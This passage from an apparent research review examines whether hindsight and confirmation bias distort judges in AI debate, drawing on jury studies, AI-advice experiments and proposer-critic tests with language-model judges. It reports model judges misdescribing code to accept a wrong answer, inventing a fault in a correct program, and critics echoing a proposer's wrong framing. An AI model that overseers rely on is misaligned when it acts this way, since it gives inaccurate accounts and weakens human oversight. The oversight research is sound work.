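The finding also needs more independent support. Roese and Vohs cite six papers for the difference between two and ten reasons, and Sanna and Schwarz co-wrote all six. Other researchers have found that difficulty matters in a related task. Munnich and colleagues describe a study in which Hirt, Kardes and Markman asked people to imagine different winners of a basketball division. Judgments were less biased towards the expected winner after people imagined another strong team winning than after they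 imagined a weak team winning. The effect appeared in people who enjoy thinking hard and carried over to their judgments about American football and television comedies. But the researchers varied how plausible the alternative was, not how many reasons people had to find.

*Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* came closer to the original comparison. Students had to name a larger number of alternative diagnoses, a smaller number, or none. One aim was to test whether naming more would make students more confident in their first diagnosis. The exercise did not affect accuracy. However, the students were questioning their own first guess rather than an outcome they knew to be true, and accuracy is not a measure of hindsight bias. The study is therefore not a failed replication of the reversal, though it gives no reason to expect large benefits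 from longer lists.

### A defence lawyer's closing argument

In these experiments, people had to find the other side's case themselves. In court, a lawyer presents it to them. Stallard and Worthington (1998), in *Reducing the Hindsight Bias Utilizing Attorney Closing Arguments*, showed people one of three videotaped versions of the closing arguments in a commercial lawsuit. One version was for the foresight group. The second revealed the outcome, and the third revealed it but also included a strategy against hindsight bias in the defence's argument. The strategy reduced the bias. (The journal later published a correction to one of the reported measures.)

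Pitera (2006) describes a similar strategy, which a series of mock trials supported. Merrie Jo Pitera runs a jury consultancy and appears to be the Merrie Jo Stallard of the 1998 study, so the two reports are probably not independent. In the mock trials, significantly fewer jurors found negligence when the defence did four things:

- offered a plausible alternative to what had happened
- presented information that nobody could have foreseen and that became available only later
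- asked jurors several times to focus on the period before the outcome
- cautioned them against "Monday-morning quarterbacking", or criticising a football team's decisions the day after the game

#### The warning, the lawyer or the arguments?

The warning is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since Pitera herself says that jury instructions and single warnings are not effective. An appeal from an advocate is not enough either. The city's lawyer in the flood experiment made one, with no detectable benefit.

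Pitera's strategy also included a specific alternative and an account of what people could not have known at the time. Those arguments are the most likely reason for the difference, but the experiments also used different cases, and Pitera's lawyers repeated their appeals. A warning may work only when arguments come with it, by giving jurors a reason to take those arguments seriously.

A more basic problem is that good arguments can help a defendant without reducing hindsight bias. Suppose 25 per cent of a foresight group would blame a company, compared with 55 per cent of jurors who know about the accident, a bias of 30 points. If a new closing argument lowers both figures by 15 points, to 10 and 40 per cent, it has made the defence more convincing to both groups, but the bias is still 30 points. Anyone who compared the jurors' new figure with the foresight group's old one would wrongly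 conclude that the argument had halved the bias.

A better test would give the foresight group the same additional arguments as far as possible. It would also separate the parts of the strategy, with some jurors hearing only a warning, others only an alternative account and others both. The trial judge could warn half of the jurors and the defence lawyer could warn the other half, which would show whether the speaker matters.

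There are reasons to expect that having a defence lawyer argue for the other outcome makes a difference, but the effect could go either way. Jurors know that a defence lawyer has to defend the client, so they may discount what the lawyer tells them. But a lawyer can argue hard without worrying about being disliked, because lawyers don't have to get along with the jurors afterwards. By contrast, Fischhoff notes that organisations sometimes appoint a "devil's advocate" to argue for unpopular views, and that these people often either give in to the group or are shut out when they take the role seriously.

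A closing argument in a real trial also has more to overcome, because by then the jurors have heard all the evidence and the other side's lawyer has argued that the harm was easy to foresee. Pitera therefore recommends raising the problem of hindsight from jury selection onwards. Peters points out that real jurors also have more facts, face higher stakes and discuss the case with each other. He thinks these features together could weaken the bias considerably, but he wants researchers to test this before anyone changes the law to protect defendants.

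### Finding reasons and hearing them

Most of the evidence for considering the opposite comes from studies in which people produced the reasons themselves, including those by Slovic and Fischhoff, Arkes, and Sanna and Schwarz. The evidence for reasons supplied by an advocate comes mainly from the courtroom studies, which presented warnings and arguments together. A judge who listens to an opposing lawyer or an AI critic is also given reasons by an advocate.

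It is not obvious whether reasons for the other outcome work better when people think of them on their own or when an opponent supplies them. People who have to find a reason must search the evidence again, and may notice other neglected facts as they do so. They are also unlikely to dismiss their own reasons as attempts to win. But an expert opponent may point out a flaw that the judge would have missed even after an hour of searching.

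Listing ten reasons may also have a different effect in a debate, because a judge who hears ten arguments from an opponent does not have to struggle to think of them. The number alone should therefore not make the other side seem implausible. Weak or confusing arguments still might, if the judge takes the difficulty of following them as a sign that the case is poor. The experiments on two and ten thoughts did not test this.

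Some evidence suggests that supplying an explanation can make an outcome seem less surprising or more obvious. Munnich and colleagues describe a study by Maguire and colleagues about surprising events, such as someone oversleeping on the day of an important meeting. People who read that a power cut had stopped the alarm were less surprised than people who had to come up with their own explanation. In another study, Wong gave people either the real results of research on teaching or the opposite results. Both seemed more obvious when an explanation came with them.

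These explanations supported the outcome that people had heard about, but an opponent has to argue against it. Maguire and colleagues think their explanation worked because it gave a definite cause for the event. An opponent can usually say only what might have happened instead, which may be less persuasive. The results also suggest that the lawyer or AI system defending the known or proposed answer can strengthen the bias by explaining that answer well. The opponent may then have to overcome the explanation as well as the answer itself.

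The third group in the experiments by Munnich and colleagues read a ready-made explanation of the actual result and then had to explain a different result themselves. They showed no consistent sign of extra bias. This is only a hint that the second step helped, because no group skipped it. Still, it suggests that a judge hearing two advocates could write down one reason why each possible answer might be right before deciding, as Arkes's clinicians did, instead of relying only on the opponent to supply those reasons.

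## Whether a proposed answer acts on a judge like a known outcome

Almost every experiment on hindsight bias gave people an answer that they took to be true. The judge of an AI debate sees an answer that may be wrong, and knows this. The research applies to such a judge only if the following argument holds:

1. Knowing an outcome makes the evidence for it look stronger.
2. Seeing a proposed answer that nobody has confirmed does the same.
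3. The judge has no estimate from before seeing the answer, and so has nothing to correct towards.
4. The judge therefore overrates the support for the proposed answer.

There is good evidence that knowing an outcome makes the evidence for it seem stronger. Fischhoff's students gave more weight to facts that fitted the ending they had heard, and the pooled studies found a bias of about 0.39 standard deviations. But most of those studies asked how likely an outcome had seemed, and few asked how strongly particular facts supported it. In a debate, a judge may think an answer more likely simply because a good model proposed it, without misreading any evidence.

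### Trust and bias in the same number

Odds help to separate reasonable trust from bias. Suppose a judge has to choose between two answers and starts at even odds. A model that is right 75 per cent of the time proposes one of them, which is a good reason to move to 3:1. The judge then reads a piece of evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if the proposed answer is right as if it is wrong, so it is worth 2:1. By Bayes' rule, the judge should multiply the two:

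3/1 × 2/1 = 6/1

Odds of 6:1 are a probability of 86 per cent. If seeing the answer makes the same evidence seem worth 4:1, the judge reaches 12:1, or 92 per cent.

| Judge | Worth of the proposal | Apparent worth of the evidence | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, model right 75% of the time | 3:1 | 2:1 | 6:1 | 86% |
| Biased, model right 75% of the time | 3:1 | 4:1 | 12:1 | 92% |
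| Unbiased, answer chosen by coin toss | 1:1 | 2:1 | 2:1 | 67% |
| Biased, answer chosen by coin toss | 1:1 | 4:1 | 4:1 | 80% |

A judge who never saw the proposal would reach 67 per cent from the evidence alone. An experimenter who compared this judge with the biased one at 92 per cent would find a gap of 25 points. Of those points, 19 would be justified trust in a good model and only six would be bias.

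In some consultancy experiments, a coin toss decides which answer the AI system argues for. The proposal then carries no information, so a judge who knows about the coin toss is making an error if merely seeing the answer raises their estimate above 67 per cent. The system's arguments may still be informative, for example if they are less convincing for wrong answers.

The multiplication also assumes that the evidence is separate from the proposal. If the model chose its answer after reading the same passage as the judge, the 3:1 already includes some of what the passage shows, and multiplying to get 6:1 counts that part twice. A judge can become overconfident in this way without any hindsight bias.

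A rise from 86 to 92 per cent would rarely change a verdict, but the same distortion matters more when the model is wrong. Suppose the judge finds a flaw in the proposed answer that counts 4:1 against it. The odds that the answer is right fall from 3:1 to 3:4, or 43 per cent, and the judge rejects it. If having the answer in mind makes the flaw look half as serious, so that it counts 2:1 against the answer, the odds are 3:2, or 60 per cent, and the judge accepts it.

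### Whether the judge has to believe the answer

False endings to the Gurkha war affected Fischhoff's students much as the true one did, so an answer doesn't have to be correct to distort judgment. But the students had no reason to doubt what they read. When Hasher and colleagues convinced people that an answer was mistaken, the bias went away. A proposed answer falls between these cases, since the judge neither accepts it as fact nor knows it to be false.

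Relevance also seems to matter. In *Hindsight bias in the absence of outcome knowledge* (Kreis, Pachur and Groß, 2021), 292 people estimated the populations of countries. One group saw the same figures as people who received direct feedback, but thought the figures were film budgets. This group showed no hindsight bias, while people who received relevant feedback did, even when the feedback was indirect. A debater's proposed answer is relevant to the question, so the judge isn't protected in the way the film-budget group was.

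There is also evidence that people can be influenced by answers they do not believe. Kelley and Lindsay showed people a list of plausible answers to general-knowledge questions and told them that the answers were wrong. People still gave those answers more often, and more confidently, than they would have without the list. Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, cite this experiment as a sign that people struggle to keep information out of their later judgments.

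#### Treating an answer as true for a moment

A judge might overrate an answer just by checking whether it fits the evidence. Koehler's (1991) review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, found that people became more confident in a possibility after being asked to explain or imagine it. Koehler argued that people do this by temporarily assuming the possibility is true and asking how well it accounts for the facts. Doing so changes how they see the problem, weigh the evidence and look for information, which puts other possibilities at a disadvantage. If Koehler is right, any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it.

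Tešić and Hahn likewise conclude that studies consistently show that giving an explanation for an event increases confidence in it. Some of this added confidence may be reasonable, because someone who doubted that an answer could explain the evidence learns something on finding that it can. But it is a mistake to stop there, because the other answer might explain the evidence just as well. A judge who asks which of the two answers fits better has to consider both, so Koehler's account gives less reason to expect a bias in that judge.

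#### Another person's guess

Koehler and Beauregard came closest to testing whether an unconfirmed answer affects people the way a known one does. In their first experiment, 40 of 120 students at the University of Waterloo acted as advisers and guessed the years of 100 historical events, such as Verdi's composition of *Aida*. Two other students received each adviser's guesses. One saw the adviser's guess before making their own, and the other saw it afterwards. Both then estimated the probability that the true year fell within a fixed range around the adviser's guess.

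By the time they gave this probability, both students knew the event and the adviser's guess. Yet across three experiments, students who saw the guess first had more confidence in it, although the timing should not have mattered if they used the guess only as information. Seeing the guess first had also shifted what they regarded as their own independent estimates. Koehler and Beauregard call this an illusion of confirmation, in which a student moves towards the adviser without noticing and then takes the resulting agreement as a sign that the adviser is right.

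This is good evidence that an unconfirmed answer can bias people, because reasonable trust in the adviser cannot easily explain the difference. However, the students who guessed first had the advantage of a second opinion that the adviser had not influenced. When that opinion differed from the adviser's, they had a reason for doubt that the other students lacked.

The experiments still differ from a debate. The students dated events from memory and had no passage or argument to assess, so the experiments measured their estimates, not how they read evidence. A numerical estimate can also shift slightly without the person noticing, which may not be true of a choice between two answers.

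Judges might also give the model's proposal too little weight. Koehler and Beauregard note that people generally give their own opinion more weight than advice. If a judge treats the proposal as worth 1.5:1 when it is worth 3:1, and then treats evidence worth 2:1 as worth 4:1, the two mistakes cancel out and the judge still reaches the correct 6:1. We couldn't detect either mistake from the judge's final answer.

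### Seeing AI advice first or second

Several recent experiments varied whether people saw AI advice before or after making up their own minds. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to three groups. For each classroom scenario they read, the trainees chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. One group answered, saw an AI recommendation and then answered again. Another saw the recommendation before answering, and a third never saw one.

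Half of the recommendations contained a deliberate error. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and completed the work. The misleading recommendation was to call on students at random, because the student's silence supposedly meant they were not engaged.

| Measure | Answered before seeing the advice | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and reason both correct, misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
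| Plan and reason both copied from misleading advice | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Plan and reason both correct, good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Trainees who saw misleading advice first also did worse than those who saw no AI advice. The difference appeared in the reasons they chose as well as the plans. When the advice was misleading, 40.6 per cent of those who saw it first chose the correct reason, compared with 58.5 per cent of those who answered first. This suggests that the advice affected how trainees interpreted the scenario, although they may have copied the reason along with the plan.

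Yan's design does not show why answering first helped. Answering first made the trainees think about the scenario, but it also gave them an answer to defend and a chance to compare two answers. They may have looked harder at the advice because it contradicted their own answer, rather than because they had read the scenario without bias.

The benefit also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Across all 12 scenarios, answering first raised accuracy by about 7.6 points. If only a quarter of the recommendations had been misleading and everything else had stayed the same, the gain would have been about 3.3 points.

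Doctors using a more reliable system did not clearly benefit from answering before they saw its analysis. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 clinicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians who used only conventional resources scored 75 per cent, those who saw the AI's analysis before giving their own scored 85 per cent, and those who saw it afterwards scored 82 per cent. The 3-point difference between the two AI groups was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On final diagnoses and next steps, the clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9 points.

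The clinicians may still have been biased towards the AI's answers. The AI alone scored about as well as the clinicians who used it, so moving towards its answers would usually have improved their scores. A bias towards a proposed answer does harm mainly when the answer is wrong, and an average over mostly good advice can hide that harm.

AI systems may have the same weakness. Everett and colleagues compared the clinician's initial diagnoses with the AI's supposedly independent analysis in 58 cases. All three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis in 48 per cent of cases when the clinician had gone first, compared with 3 per cent when the AI had gone first. An AI judge that has read a proposed answer could be drawn towards it in a similar way, but the AI in this trial was not judging a debate.

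Order has a similar effect on shoppers. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated four products, including a camera and a dog leash, before and after seeing an AI summary of reviews and a set of customer reviews. The researchers made positive and negative versions of each summary by reversing its judgments. The summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they saw it before the customer reviews, but by only about 0.4 when they saw it after them. Order hardly changed the influence of the customer reviews.

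Some of the drop is sensible, because shoppers who have already read the reviews have less to learn from a summary of them. The result is more encouraging for debate than Yan's. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people changed their attitude to the product after about 78 per cent of the sets of reviews they read, but after only 54 per cent of the summaries. Detailed evidence could therefore still change the attitudes of people who had started with an AI summary. But many of them underestimated how much the summary had influenced them, and a judge who makes the same mistake will not see any need to correct for it.

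### An estimate to correct towards

A judge who studies the problem before reading the proposed answer may form an estimate that the answer hasn't influenced, but a judge who reads both together does not. Research on AI advice suggests that forming an estimate first makes people harder to sway. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), the longer people spent reaching their own decision, the less likely the AI was to change it. People without prior knowledge of AI easily gave up a correct choice for a misleading suggestion.

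Confidence was also associated with resistance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale went with 42 per cent lower odds of adopting the AI's answer, though resisting that answer is a mistake when the AI is right. The data came from only 27 people, and neither study assigned people at random to think longer or feel surer. Easy questions may lead people to think quickly, feel confident or both, whatever the AI does.

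Even experts who have already made their own estimate move far toward a suggested one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathologists gave AI advice an average weight of 0.51. A pathologist who first estimates 20, sees the AI suggest 40 and settles on 30 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The pathologists gave the advice more weight under time pressure. The researchers describe this as anchoring, but someone averaging two equally good estimates would also give the advice a weight of 0.5. Averaging independent estimates generally improves accuracy, as Koehler and Beauregard point out, so we can't tell from the weight alone how much of the movement was a mistake.

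To correct for hindsight bias, a debate judge needs to assess how strong the evidence is without being influenced by the proposed answer. An early guess about the answer is not enough, because much of the evidence may arrive with the proposed answer or during the debate. Yan's trainees had read the whole scenario when they first answered, whereas a judge who guesses before reading any arguments records only a hunch.

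Judges who made no earlier estimate could still apply a general discount, but they would not know from a warning how large to make it. Koehler and Beauregard cite work by Wilson and colleagues in which an irrelevant number still influenced people's estimates even when they were warned or rewarded for accuracy.

### Judges who knew that the model was usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people whose position was much closer to a debate judge's. The participants answered difficult questions with help from an AI model that they knew was usually, but not always, correct.

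#### Study 1: questioning the model

In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They first gave a probability for each answer on their own, then questioned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, for as long as they liked and gave new probabilities.

The researchers had asked the model every question beforehand, and they call its answers guesses. They chose the questions so that the model's guess was correct for three of the four each person received. After the conversations, the probability people gave to the model's guess had risen from 0.53 to 0.81.

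The figure of 0.81 doesn't necessarily show too much trust in a model that was right 75 per cent of the time, because it comes from an average of log-odds. Averaging log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) gives great weight to answers close to certainty. If one person says 50 per cent and another says 99 per cent, their average is 74.5 per cent, but their average log-odds correspond to 91 per cent.

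People did respond to whether the model was right. Their odds in favour of its guess rose about 4.5-fold when the guess was correct (a log-odds increase of 1.51) and about 2.2-fold when it was wrong (an increase of 0.80).

An unbiased judge could have produced much the same pattern. Trusting a model that is right three times out of four adds 1.10 to the log-odds of its guess. If evidence from the conversations then added about 0.4 when the guess was correct and subtracted about 0.3 when it was wrong, the total shifts would be 1.5 for correct guesses and 0.8 for wrong ones. The average shifts therefore do not show that people misread anything.

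Their accuracy rose from about 55 to 71 per cent, but always agreeing with the model's guess would have scored 75 per cent. People reached the correct answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the guess was wrong. The overall accuracy implies that they also got about 100 of the 576 cases wrong in which the guess was right. So they failed to catch most of the model's errors, yet they lost more by departing from its correct guesses than they gained by rejecting its wrong ones.

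Some of their successes depended little on careful judging. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had guessed wrong beforehand but supported the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed contradictions in the model's replies, pieced the answer together from those replies, or did both.

#### Arguments for both answers

Before their conversation, half of the participants also read two arguments from the model, one for each answer. This resembles a single-turn debate and is a form of considering the opposite.

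The people who read the arguments moved less towards the model's guess. Their odds shifted by a factor of about 2.9 (1.07 log-odds), compared with 5.0 (1.60 log-odds) for those who did not read them. Their overall accuracy was 73 per cent, against 69 per cent without the arguments, but their gain in accuracy was not significantly larger. They were also more accurate when the guess was wrong, though this result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs a further test.

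People who read both arguments also had a worse Brier score, which measures how well probabilities match what turns out to be true. In its simplest form, it is the average of

(stated probability − result)²

where the result is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Someone who gives an answer 80 per cent scores 0.04 if it is correct and 0.64 if it is wrong, so lower is better. The average was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them.

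This can happen even when doubt helps to catch errors. Suppose a model is right 75 per cent of the time. A judge who always gives its answer a 75 per cent chance of being right averages a score of 0.188, where lower is better, while a more doubtful judge who always says 60 per cent averages 0.21. If the model were right only half the time, the doubtful judge would do better, with 0.26 against 0.31. Recchia and colleagues similarly think that the difference might not appear with a less reliable model.

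Half of the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus if an AI model became much more accurate by imitating their way of questioning. The possible bonus made no significant difference to their accuracy or to how far they followed the model.

#### Study 2: twenty minutes of research

People in the second study had more time and could use outside sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, over several weeks, on the same kinds of subject. For each question, people gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final probability. GPT-4's answers were correct 75 per cent of the time.

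Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. The list did not help. Participants with the list answered correctly 73 per cent of the time, and those without it 74 per cent. Experts thought only about 40 per cent of GPT-4's suggested questions were likely to guide a non-expert's research productively.

Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, including when the answer was wrong. This happened even in the second wave of the study, when people earned $15 for each correct answer. Overall, though, research roughly doubled the odds that people without the list gave to the correct answer.

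This is harder to explain as reasonable trust than the shifts in Study 1. People had already given a new probability after reading GPT-4's answer, so they could already have allowed for its reliability. And if people interpret evidence correctly, research should on average lower their confidence in a wrong answer, because evidence tends to favor the truth.

### Deference and confirmation bias

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, uses the term to include partiality towards "a hypothesis in hand", so a person can be biased towards an answer without already believing it. A person may become more confident in an answer whenever any claim made in its favour turns out to be true, even one that is irrelevant to the choice.

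One of the Lojban questions shows how this could happen. The task was to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed only in the word for "cry", and GPT-4 began its reasoning by translating the opening words they shared. If someone looked up those words and found GPT-4's translation correct, they would have confirmed one of its claims but learned nothing about which option was right. The likelihood ratio of that evidence is 1:1, but a person with GPT-4's answer in mind may count it as support for that answer.

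Deference can explain much of the rest. People knew that the model was usually right and that they knew little about the subject, so it was sensible to agree with it unless they found a clear mistake. After twenty minutes without finding one, they may have felt that they had checked the answer successfully. Results from ten further people, who did the research without seeing any AI answers, fit this account. They were about as accurate on average, at 73 per cent, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 for those who saw GPT-4's answers without the list. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have moved the scores of both weak and strong researchers towards its own 75 per cent, though ten people are too few to be sure.

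Misleading sources are another possibility. If GPT-4 learned a mistake from web pages that people then found in their searches, those pages would seem to confirm the mistake, however fairly people read them.

None of these explanations requires hindsight bias. Neither study could isolate that bias, because participants gathered their own evidence, and someone with an answer in mind may ask different questions and open different pages. The studies show that knowing a model's answer can be a problem for judges, but not that it affects them the way knowing an outcome does.

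The problem may arise even when nobody shows the judge an answer. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect. A person checking whether a powerful model really shares human goals already knows that the model says it does, and may have good reason to think it competent. Recchia and colleagues call for tests of whether oversight methods still work when judges start with such a belief.

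None of these experiments varied only whether a debate judge saw the proposed answer before rating the evidence. Koehler and Beauregard isolated the effect of order most cleanly, but they used dates of historical events. Yan used written evidence, but people who answered first also committed themselves to an answer.

Researchers could separate the effect of seeing a proposed answer from trust in the model by choosing the answer at random and telling the judges so. They could then ask the judges how many times more likely the evidence would be if one answer were true than if the other were. If judges who saw the proposal said four times on average, and those who had not seen it said two, trust in the model could not explain the difference.

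However, judges who know about the coin toss may dismiss the proposal, much as people ignored population figures that they took for film budgets. A second version would therefore have to use answers that the model chose and tell the judges how often the model is right. Judges could then reasonably give those answers a higher probability, but the same evidence should still be worth 2:1.

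## Whether an opponent corrects the judge in AI debate

An opponent gives a debate judge reasons to doubt the proposed answer, but the judge can use those reasons without reading the original evidence any more fairly. In the earlier odds example, a proposal worth 3:1 and evidence worth 2:1 justified odds of 6:1, but the evidence looked like 4:1 to a biased judge, who reached 12:1. An opponent then offers a counterargument worth 1:3, meaning that it is three times as likely to turn up if the answer is wrong as if it is right. An unbiased judge would now reach

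3/1 × 2/1 × 1/3 = 2/1

or 67 per cent.

A biased judge may respond to a counterargument in several ways. In offsetting, the judge weighs the counterargument correctly but still overrates the evidence for the answer, and ends at odds of 4:1 instead of 2:1. In removal, the counterargument leads the judge to rate the evidence again, at 2:1, and the final odds are correct. In cancellation, the judge exaggerates both sides equally, rating the evidence at 4:1 and the counterargument at 1:6. The final odds are again 2:1, although both ratings are wrong.

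| Judge | Apparent worth of the evidence | Apparent worth of the counterargument | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 2:1 | 1:3 | 2:1 | 67% |
| Biased, offsetting | 4:1 | 1:3 | 4:1 | 80% |
| Biased at first, removal | 2:1 | 1:3 | 2:1 | 67% |
| Biased, cancellation | 4:1 | 1:6 | 2:1 | 67% |

The two exaggerations cancel only if they match. Suppose the judge starts at odds of 3:1 and exaggerates strong arguments more than weak ones, so that 2:1 looks like 4:1 but 1:3 looks like 1:9. The judge then ends at 4:3, or 57 per cent, which is too doubtful, since the correct odds are 2:1, or 67 per cent.

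All of these judges would accept the answer, so their verdicts would not show how they differ. In this example, the bias changes the verdict only if the counterargument is worth between 1:6 and 1:12. An opponent can therefore make verdicts more accurate by offsetting the bias without reducing it, much as a defence lawyer's good closing argument can help a client without making the jurors less prone to hindsight bias. To tell the two effects apart, researchers would need separate ratings of the evidence and the counterargument, but recent debate experiments have recorded only verdicts and sometimes confidence.

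### Critics that helped and critics that did not

Elasky and colleagues tested proposer-critic debate on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In each of five pairings, a stronger model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker model judged whether the proposer's answer was correct.

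They scored the judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy flatters a judge that accepts everything. For each kind of answer, correct and wrong, a judge's F1 score is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Macro-F1 is the average of a judge's F1 scores on correct and wrong answers. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that accepts all of them is right 75 per cent of the time. It scores 0.86 on correct answers but 0 on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.43. A judge that catches 15 of the 25 wrong answers and rejects 5 correct ones is right 85 per cent of the time and has a macro-F1 of 0.78.

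| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) | Verdicts that accepted a wrong answer, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% |
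| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% |

Debate beat consultancy significantly in three pairings, where the share of verdicts that accepted a wrong answer fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and wrongful rejections hardly changed. Because these shares include verdicts on correct answers, they understate the improvement on wrong ones. About a quarter of the larger Qwen model's answers were wrong, and its judge accepted roughly 60 per cent of those under consultancy and about a third under debate. In the other two pairings, the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points, but not one as large as 14.

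#### What made the difference

According to Elasky and colleagues, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says instead of just reporting it. In both unsuccessful pairings, the critic was either hardly better or slightly worse than a judge that saw only the answer.

The researchers had a Claude Opus model label samples of the judges' reasoning to study how the judges reached their verdicts. In the successful pairings, judges did their own checking in 78 to 100 per cent of their correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. No person has checked these labels, though a few labelling mistakes are unlikely to explain a drop that large. Neither condition was met in the same two pairings, so the results do not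 show whether either would be enough alone.

A good objection cannot correct the judge if the judge dismisses it, as happened in one programming problem. The proposer's program gave the wrong output when the input was zero, and the critic pointed this out. The gpt-oss judge then wrote in a table that the program treated zero as a special case, which it did not, and accepted the answer with 99 per cent confidence.

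In one puzzle, a consultant claimed that the correct grid consisted of four copies of the input, some of them mirrored. The Opus judge checked the rows the consultant had already checked, found they matched, and accepted the answer. It didn't test the rule on a worked example, which would have shown that the rule was false. In the debate about the same puzzle, the critic objected to the duplicate copies but later dropped the objection. The judge returned to the objection, checked all five worked examples, and rejected the answer.

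This second verdict comes closest to removal in the study, because the judge returned to material it already had and read it differently. But the judge also made a new check and may have changed its verdict because of the new evidence this produced, which would be offsetting. The overall scores are compatible with offsetting, removal or cancellation.

Elasky and colleagues call the judge's mistake in the consultancy "frame inheritance", meaning that the judge tests an answer against the proposer's rule instead of against the problem. The Claude reviewer found it in 89 to 100 per cent of cases where a judge accepted a wrong answer to a puzzle. Frame inheritance resembles the way Fischhoff's students organised the details of a war around the ending they had heard, but it can also happen because checking someone else's rule takes less work than finding another one.

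The critics made the same mistake. In 85 to 100 per cent of the reviewed cases where they agreed with a wrong answer, they had adopted the proposer's framing. As critic, Opus 4.6 approved about half of the wrong answers it had given as proposer. In those cases both sides supported the wrong answer, so the judge heard no case against it. A critic that reads the answer first may need as much protection from its influence as the judge does.

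In the successful pairings, the judges' macro-F1 ended within 3 points of the critic's own, so a judge that copied the critic's verdict every time would have scored about as well. Copying is therefore another, simpler possible explanation for their success, although the labels suggest that the judges did more than copy. A developer could still get much of the benefit by asking the critic alone, provided the critic has no reason to mislead.

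#### A judge that was too strict

Seeing a proposed answer does not always make a judge too generous. Elasky and colleagues also tested judges that saw the answer but no arguments. Without arguments, Opus 4.5 wrongly rejected correct answers in 21.0 per cent of its verdicts and accepted wrong ones in 16.0 per cent. Adding the critic's opening statement raised the judge's acceptance rate by 33.3 points for correct answers and 8.5 points for wrong ones. The critic mainly helped this judge by supporting correct answers that the judge could not have worked out itself.

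The same judge, Opus 4.5, accepted wrong answers in 27.7 per cent of its verdicts after reading the consultant's defence, compared with 16.0 per cent after seeing the answer alone. Debate lowered the rate to 18.5 per cent. Much of the over-endorsement that debate corrected in this pairing therefore came from the consultant's arguments rather than from seeing the answer. With the Gemini judge and the larger Qwen judge, debate did better than the answer alone, by 5.0 and 8.3 points.

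#### More speeches, more consultants and better judges

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. In the pairing with the smallest judge, rebuttals changed 104 rejections to acceptances and 28 acceptances to rejections, but the scores did not improve. One independent criticism was enough to produce the benefit, and it took less computation than a full debate.

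The critic might have helped only by adding text and computation. To test this, Elasky and colleagues had two consultants work out and defend their own answers without seeing each other's work. Compared with using one consultant, macro-F1 was 2.1 points higher for the larger Qwen pairing, which is not a significant difference, and 5.6 points lower for the smaller pairing. They did not compare two consultants directly with debate, and debate did not help the smaller pairing. The evidence that a critic adds more than a second consultant therefore comes only from the larger pairing, where the gain was 14.0 points with a critic and 2.1 with a second consultant.

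The critic made less difference when the judge was stronger. With the 122B model as judge instead of the 35B model, the advantage of debate over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Scores in debate stayed about the same, but the larger judge was much better at assessing an answer without help.

The judge's instructions also mattered. They warned the judge to treat the proposer's defence as possibly biased and told it to test the program itself. Removing these passages, along with two others about the standard of proof and what to do when in doubt, raised the 35B judge's macro-F1 in consultancy from 0.69 to 0.77. Elasky and colleagues think the instructions had led it to overrule correct answers. In one debate, it invented a fault in a correct program that both debaters had approved. The simpler instructions made the gpt-oss judge worse, partly because it gave more verdicts in an unreadable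 format. Since the researchers removed all four passages together, we can't tell what effect the warning about bias had alone. With a critic present, the change hardly affected the 35B judge. With the simpler instructions, its gain from debate was 7.3 points, which is probably the fairer estimate for this pairing.

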